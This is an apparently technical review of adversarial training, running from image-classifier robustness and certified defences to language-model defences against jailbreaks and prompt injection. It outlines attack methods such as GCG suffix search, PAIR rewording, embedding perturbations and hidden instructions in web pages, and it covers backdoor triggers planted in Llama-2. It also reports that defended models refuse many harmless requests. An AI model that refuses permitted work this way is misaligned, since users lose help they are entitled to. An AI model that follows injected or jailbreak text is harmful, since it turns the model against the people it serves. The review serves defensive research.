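Even the best entry gets more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong under changes that people barely notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class.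 If nearly every direction leads to images that the network classifies as a cat, a small change to any photograph is likely to reach one. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions for the more robust ones, but even for the best they varied in far more than the photographs did. This correlation is consistent with their explanation but does not show which property causes the other.

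### ImageNet and the loss of clean accuracy

For ImageNet, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) offers slightly fewer networks for download than its leaderboard lists. The perturbation budget is 4, a quarter of the maximum that Kurakin and colleagues used, so the leaderboard's figures are not comparable with their 2016 results.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
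| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, random-start FGSM (Wong et al., 2020) | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman et al., 2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem (Singh et al., 2023) | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem (Singh et al., 2023) | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| Swin-L (Liu et al., 2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with MIMIR (Xu et al.) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

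The two leading entries are effectively tied. The test uses 5,000 images, so the 0.12-point difference between them amounts to six images.

On ImageNet, newer network designs made a large difference. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein note that most research on adversarial training had used small datasets and ResNets, and they develop a training scheme that works across newer designs. Their ConvNeXt-T is about the same size as a ResNet-50 but is 14.5 points more robust than the best ResNet-50 in the table and 8.7 points more accurate on clean images, though part of that gain comes from the training scheme. These networks are still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated its test images with four robust ImageNet classifiers, including a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, and evaluated 17 others from RobustBench.

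Robust networks now have higher clean accuracy than they did in 2018, but so do ordinary ones. Bunzel compared robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use an approximate match, such as a smaller network in place of WideResNet-70-16. Counting only exact matches, the CIFAR-10 gap is 7.9 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network of any design.

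### Certified defences

The robust accuracies above are all upper bounds. A certified defence also gives a lower bound, because it comes with a proof for each image it certifies.

One RobustBench entry, a five-layer network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, has both a proven and an empirical figure for robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies within that 0.4-point range. The original Madry network has no comparable proof, but it scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, almost as high as the certified network scores on clean images. A user has to choose between a lower robust accuracy with a proof and a higher one supported by years of failed attempts to reduce it.

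Many certificates calculate limits on how far each value inside the network can move. If one unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives limits on the final scores. These limits are often much wider than the values a real attack could produce, because they allow a and b to take their worst values at the same time even when no single image would cause both. Developers can train a network to keep the limits tight, but that restricts what it can learn.

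Randomised smoothing, which Rice and colleagues list among the certified methods and credit to Cohen et al. and others, works differently. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, and the most common class would win with probability at least p, which is above one half. Then no change with an l2 norm below

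R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The formula holds for any classifier, however large, because it depends only on how often each answer occurs under noise.

This guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network and the method has to estimate it from samples. It covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs many passes through the network for each image, and not the original network. Its radius is also measured in the l2 norm. An l-infinity budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 allows an l2 norm of up to 1.74, so a radius of 0.32 covers l-infinity changes of only about 1.5. To cover 8 with σ = 0.5, p would have to exceed 0.9997. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence would require about 27,000 noisy copies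 of the image to all receive the same answer, with noise strong enough to hide much of the picture.

Croce and colleagues exclude defences that use randomness from their leaderboard because most such defences only make gradients harder to use, though they acknowledge that methods with proofs are an exception. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certified methods did not match the best adversarial training against actual attacks. A comparison of certified methods with adversarial training should therefore list proved and measured figures in separate columns, with the same norm and budget.

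### What a fair comparison must state

A paper that uses either procedure as a baseline should report the following for both the baseline and the new method:

1. The full loss, including whether clean images are in the batch and what weight they have.
2. The training attack, with its norm, budget, number of steps, step size and starting point.
3. The optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, weight decay and number of passes through the data, and how much effort went into tuning them for each method.
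4. The rule for choosing the final version of the network, the held-out images used to apply it, and the accuracy at the end of training as well as at the best point.
5. The network's design and size, and every outside or generated image available during training.
6. Clean and robust accuracy for the same network, the number of test images, and the variation between repeated runs.
7. The test attacks, including AutoAttack and at least one attack designed for the new method.
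8. The computation that training required.

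## The same two objectives in language-model training

Madry training relies on a budget small enough to leave an image's meaning intact and on one correct label for each input, and text has neither. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its answer one token at a time. Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced by another. Replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite may preserve it.

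Adversarial training for language models also aims to prevent a different failure. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that a jailbreak does not have to stay close to any original prompt, since any input that produces the harmful output will do. They therefore describe adversarial training against jailbreaks as restricting what a model can output, whereas on images it makes the network smoother. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply.

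### An objective for refusals

Each harmful training example has a request x, a safe answer y (usually a short refusal) and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the allowed change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

δ* = the δ in S that maximises log f(ŷ | x + δ)

Here f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives to the answer ŷ, and S is again the set of allowed changes. The attack is targeted at one particular bad answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the training problem as

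minimise over θ: E_harmful [ −log f(y | x + δ*) + log f(ŷ | x + δ*) ] + E_ordinary [ −log f(y | x) ]

The first term, the "toward" loss, rewards the refusal, and the second, the "away" loss, penalises the harmful answer. The third, the utility loss, trains the model to answer ordinary, unattacked prompts normally, so the full loss is again the mixed objective.

The utility loss matters more in language-model training than the clean term does in image training. Attacked images still come from every class, so a network trained only on them has to learn the classes. But refusal is the right answer to every harmful request, so a model that refuses everything scores almost perfectly on the first two terms, whatever the attacker does. Xhonneux and colleagues report that Mazeika et al. needed the utility loss to prevent this. The small MNIST networks collapsed in the same way.

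The away loss can also cause trouble because it has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 lowers the loss by 9.2, even though the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with an extreme away loss generally stopped answering harmless requests, so they almost switch the term off once the loss passes a cutoff.

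### Searching over tokens

The most direct substitute for PGD is a search over real text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack by Zou et al., uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best. Mazeika and colleagues report that attacking one prompt takes 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights, which is far too slow to repeat from scratch for every batch.

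Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), carries perturbations over between batches, an idea borrowed from free adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. For each update it draws eight, improves them with five GCG steps against the current weights, and trains on them together with ordinary conversations. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool. A run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

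Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way, and GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time. It succeeded 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the most robust models under this attack. The R2D2 model also did better under every attack than Zephyr 7B, a closer comparison because it has the same base model and similar training code. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which measures the quality of conversations, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary Mistral model.

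That small drop understated the damage. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful training prompts, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused a plain command to tell a story, yet complied with a dangerous request phrased politely. It had evidently learned to respond partly to the prompt's style. Many standard benchmarks miss this because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 general-knowledge questions. The utility loss had prevented a total collapse, but the model still refused many harmless requests.

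### Perturbing the embeddings

A model's first operation is to turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇δ log f(ŷ | x + δ)), keeping each token's perturbation within ε

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues use ten of these steps and set each token's l2 budget relative to the average size of the model's embeddings.

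Most of the perturbed embeddings used in training do not correspond to any text, so nobody could type most of them as an attack. The budget also excludes most of what a real attacker does. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, the embeddings are 1.41 apart, so replacing one token with the other would take 14 times a budget of 0.1. Adding a suffix is not in the allowed set either. Even a perfect solution to the inner problem would therefore not guarantee protection against jailbreaks, and any protection would have to carry over from embedding perturbations to attacks made of text.

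In practice much of it does. Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points:

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 60.3% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5.0% | 10.0% | 99% | 56.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 61.7% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
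| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25.0% | 40.0% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 65% | 67.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90% | 67.2% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. CAT helped a great deal against GCG on all the models, but it did little or nothing against PAIR on Mistral and Phi-3-mini. The gains came from the attacks in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned two models with the CAPO loss but no attacks, the number of requests on which GCG succeeded changed by only one.

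CAPO, the method in the last row, has no utility loss. It compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model on the clean prompt, and trains on

( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log [ f(y | x + δ*) / f₀(y | x) ] − log [ f(ŷ | x + δ*) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

and f₀ is the frozen copy. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2. The model should prefer the refusal to the harmful answer by e², or about 7.4, times as much as the original did, and going further raises the loss. CAPO therefore drops the ordinary prompts but still has something to hold the model near its old behaviour.

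Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single attack step on Gemma 2B. GCG success fell by 62.5 points from 70%, at least as large a drop as with ten steps. This is surprising given the failures of one-step training on images, but GCG was the only attack tested. Ruling out gradient masking would require a multi-step attack on the embeddings. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack as a proxy because it takes less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size produces with only four models.

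The saving in computation is real, but its size depends on how it is counted. Xhonneux and colleagues say that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the model as CAPO, assuming 2,000 R2D2 updates. With the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues report, the ratio would be about 75. The gap in monetary cost is smaller still. *MixAT* (2025) estimates $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT on the same 7-billion-weight model.

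It is still unclear why training against embedding attacks helps against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a bound on the error under text attacks for a simplified linear model, and the bound improves as the embedding budget grows. This supports the approach, though the linear model is much simpler than the models people use.

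### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper, to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f and a late part g and solve

minimise over θ: Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(x_i) + δ_i ), y_i )

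The hope is that changing a model's internals directly triggers a harmful behaviour more easily than searching for the right prompt, so that training can suppress the behaviour before anyone finds that prompt. Attackers are not expected to have access to the internals themselves.

On ImageNet, training with latent attacks gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks than training with pixel attacks. The results on text were less clear. Casper and colleagues planted hidden trigger phrases in Llama-2-7B-chat, then tried to remove their effect by training on clean data. Latent attacks worked better than embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on the other, and some runs with each strengthened the model's response to the triggers. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They found that the method was sensitive to the choice of layer and that the size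 of the perturbation budget was hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the attack at specific harmful answers and perturbed four layers at once, each with its own budget. To keep the models useful, they also trained Llama 2 on ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, they instead penalised changes in its predictions on those conversations, which generally worked better.

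On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks to the training cut it to 0.9%. The success rate of PAIR attacks rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone and fell to 3.3% when the embedding and latent attacks were added. MMLU accuracy dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Since the embedding and latent attacks were added at the same time, the Llama 3 results don't show how much the latent ones contributed. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer processor hours.

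The strongest case for attacking the activations comes from models with hidden triggers, because a search over prompts is unlikely to find the trigger phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and trained them to prefer harmless answers. Adding attacks on the activations, called latent attacks, helped in all five. In one model, the average safety score on prompts containing the trigger rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with the preference training alone, and to 2.78 with latent attacks added.

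Other researchers have had trouble repeating the jailbreak results. *MixAT* retrained Llama 3 with the published latent-training code. The retrained model complied with 67.5% of the requests under at least one of the paper's attacks, compared with 40% for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

### Combining text and embedding attacks

*MixAT* addresses the problem that perturbations within an embedding budget centred on a plain request never come near a heavily reworded version of it. Its training attack first has another language model paraphrase the request persuasively, then runs PGD on the embeddings of the paraphrase. Half the batches use this attack, and the rest use PGD on the plain request. As in the other methods, the objective also includes a utility loss on ordinary data.

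*MixAT* scores each request by whether any attack in its test set succeeds, just as Carlini and colleagues recommended scoring each image by its worst case. These are results for Zephyr 7B, again on 40 requests. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests, chosen to sound suspicious, that the model answered.

| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
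|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Each method trained on one kind of attack has a weakness that an average would hide. R2D2 stops GCG completely but still fails on more than three-quarters of the requests under some other attack. Generating the training attacks against the current weights also matters. When the attacks instead came from the original model and never changed, the worst-case rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

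The paper claims a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than earlier methods, which is fair for Zephyr. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded on only 7.5% of the requests, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 80.7%. But the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%, which users would notice much sooner than the change in MMLU.

### Prompt injection and the laboratories

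Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies commonly use an automated attacker to find successful injections and then train the model on them. The training loss varies by method. Some methods train the model to imitate a correct response, others train it to prefer that response to the hijacked one, and others use reinforcement learning to reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

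When the adversarial example is an email containing an injection, the right response is to ignore the injection and carry on with the task, so a model that refuses everything does not get a low loss. These examples therefore train usefulness as well as robustness, as attacked images with their correct labels do in Madry training. Developers still have to check the model on ordinary work.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5. They report that it made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, and they reject the common view that adversarial training always does such harm. They also say that adversarial fine-tuning is clearly not enough on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack. They add that defences which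 looked good on a fixed set of attacks often failed once the attacks adapted.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes repeating the same process for an agent that operates a web browser. A language model trained by reinforcement learning generates prompt injections, tests them on a simulated copy of the agent and revises them. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work. The company said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

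OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports much better results. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models, then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of new test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of normal capabilities. This last test used new scenarios but the same attacker as in training, and models trained with the Kurakin procedure also did well against the attack they were trained on. An attacker trained from scratch against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

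Anthropic also trains its models by reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web pages. It reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and called this a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser figures include other safeguards, so they don't measure the effect of training alone.

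### No common budget, attack or leaderboard

Language models have no equivalent of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Xhonneux and colleagues used embedding budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the model and method, and budgets in latent training depend on the layer. For text attacks, the nearest equivalents are the length of a suffix and the number of attempts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Fu et al. with showing that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes of roughly the square of that length, which is one of the few results linking a training budget to a test budget. Allowing more attempts also makes an attack more likely to succeed. If each independent try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 15 tries works is 14%.

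Language models also lack a standard strong attack. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attacks on 33 models, and found that every attack failed on some model and every model was weak against some attack. GCG is the usual choice for suffixes, but a model that resists it completely can still be easy to jailbreak. Results also vary widely between attacks with the same name. Xhonneux and colleagues measured PAIR's success on the released R2D2 model at 60% in their results table and 40% in their text, while *MixAT* measured 7.5%. CAT resists PAIR far better than R2D2 does in Xhonneux and colleagues' paper, but less well than R2D2 in *MixAT*.

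Part of the disagreement may come from judging the answers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a person or another model has to decide whether text is harmful. The automatic judge in *HarmBench* agreed with people on 93.2% of answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that for some attacks most of the successes their judge counted were false. Judging errors can therefore make a measured success rate too high or too low.

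*HarmBench* proposed a common test with fixed requests, a fixed judge and a fixed answer length. Answer length alone can change a success rate by 30 points. Later papers have used its requests, but it has not become a stable ranking like RobustBench. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders cannot repeat its strongest test.

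The trained models R2D2 and CAT serve as baselines for jailbreaks, and Meta-SecAlign serves as one for prompt injection. None has a record like that of the original Madry network. *SecPO* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign with three adaptive attacks, and the best of them succeeded 94.0% of the time. The paper partly attributes this to a training loss that keeps the model close to its undefended original. The same device lets CAPO do without ordinary prompts. Against the paper's own model, which combines adversarial training with a different loss, the best of the three attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time.
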